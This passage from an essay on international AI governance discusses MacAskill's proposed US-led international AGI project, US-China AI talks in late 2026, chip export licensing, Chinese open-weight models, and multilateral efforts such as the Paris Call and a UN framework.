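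The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply. Other countries, including China, could join later. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Together, the founders would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement.

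MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly for at least a short time so that it can slow down once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be extremely valuable. The American majority could presumably order a pause in training as an ordinary decision. The allies could influence the pace through the project's safety policy, which would need a two-thirds majority, and their leaders would have access to kill switches in its data centers. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the kill switches.

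China would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models if it verifiably kept its own training runs below 10²⁷ operations, unless the project permitted larger ones. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate China's sovereignty. If China refused, they would cut it off from all AI-related trade. This offer is more generous than chip controls alone, but China might well prefer to race. Agreeing would mean accepting American majority control of the most important technology in the world, at least until definitive arrangements replaced the interim treaty. Those arrangements would be due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

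The United States would have to share some of its power with allies. In return it would get their money and researchers, and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill expects this trade to appeal much more to American leaders if they believe AI is about to improve extremely quickly. He only tentatively supports the project, and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also describes a more modest proposal, a convention that would not need a joint project. The United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed certain thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. Even a small lead would outlast a one-month pause, but governments have rarely negotiated anything so difficult in that time, so they would need to have most of the drafts ready beforehand.

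### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

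Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

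Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said they did agree that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, and he added that American labs still had to keep their lead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

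In public, at least, the American president is now the one resisting restraint. This only slightly weakens Amodei's claim that authoritarian countries are the obstacle. China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down, so Xi gives up very little by recommending caution. He has not publicly offered to limit Chinese training runs, and Trump has not tested him by asking him to.

The agreements so far cover military use, testing and warnings about accidents. None of them limits development, though officials who learn to share incident reports might find it easier to negotiate a limit later. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

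### Chips and open-weight models

The United States is trying to slow China down without its consent. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had been using data centers abroad to access chips they could not import.

The rule could have a large effect. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. In Gan's model, a slower follower gives the United States more room to pause, but American leaders have shown no interest in using that room to pause.

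The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can still buy with a licence. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own chips, and he thinks they are probably many years behind. If they succeed, the United States will lose much of its influence over Chinese computing power. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese chip factories as well as data centers.

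Moonshot and several other Chinese labs also release open-weight models, which no one could recall under a treaty. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best American models.

American firms that slow down could lose customers to Chinese open-weight models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to customize. The Cairo Review predicts that controls like the June order against Anthropic will make Chinese models more attractive abroad, since Washington can't switch them off.

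An American slowdown would also slow the Chinese labs if they depend on American ideas as heavily as Gan assumes. They would still catch up, but without new American work to copy, they might take much longer to pull ahead. If they depend mostly on their own research, an American slowdown would slow them much less. How long the United States could safely slow down alone depends heavily on how much the Chinese labs rely on American ideas, and nobody outside the labs seems to know.

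### Agreements among other countries

Some governments have tried to make progress without the two leading powers, the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The missing signatures matter more for a slowdown than the vague wording, because a stricter text would still not have bound the United States or China.

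On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. That would be very fast for a treaty, but AI's time horizons would grow about tenfold in that time if METR's trend continued.
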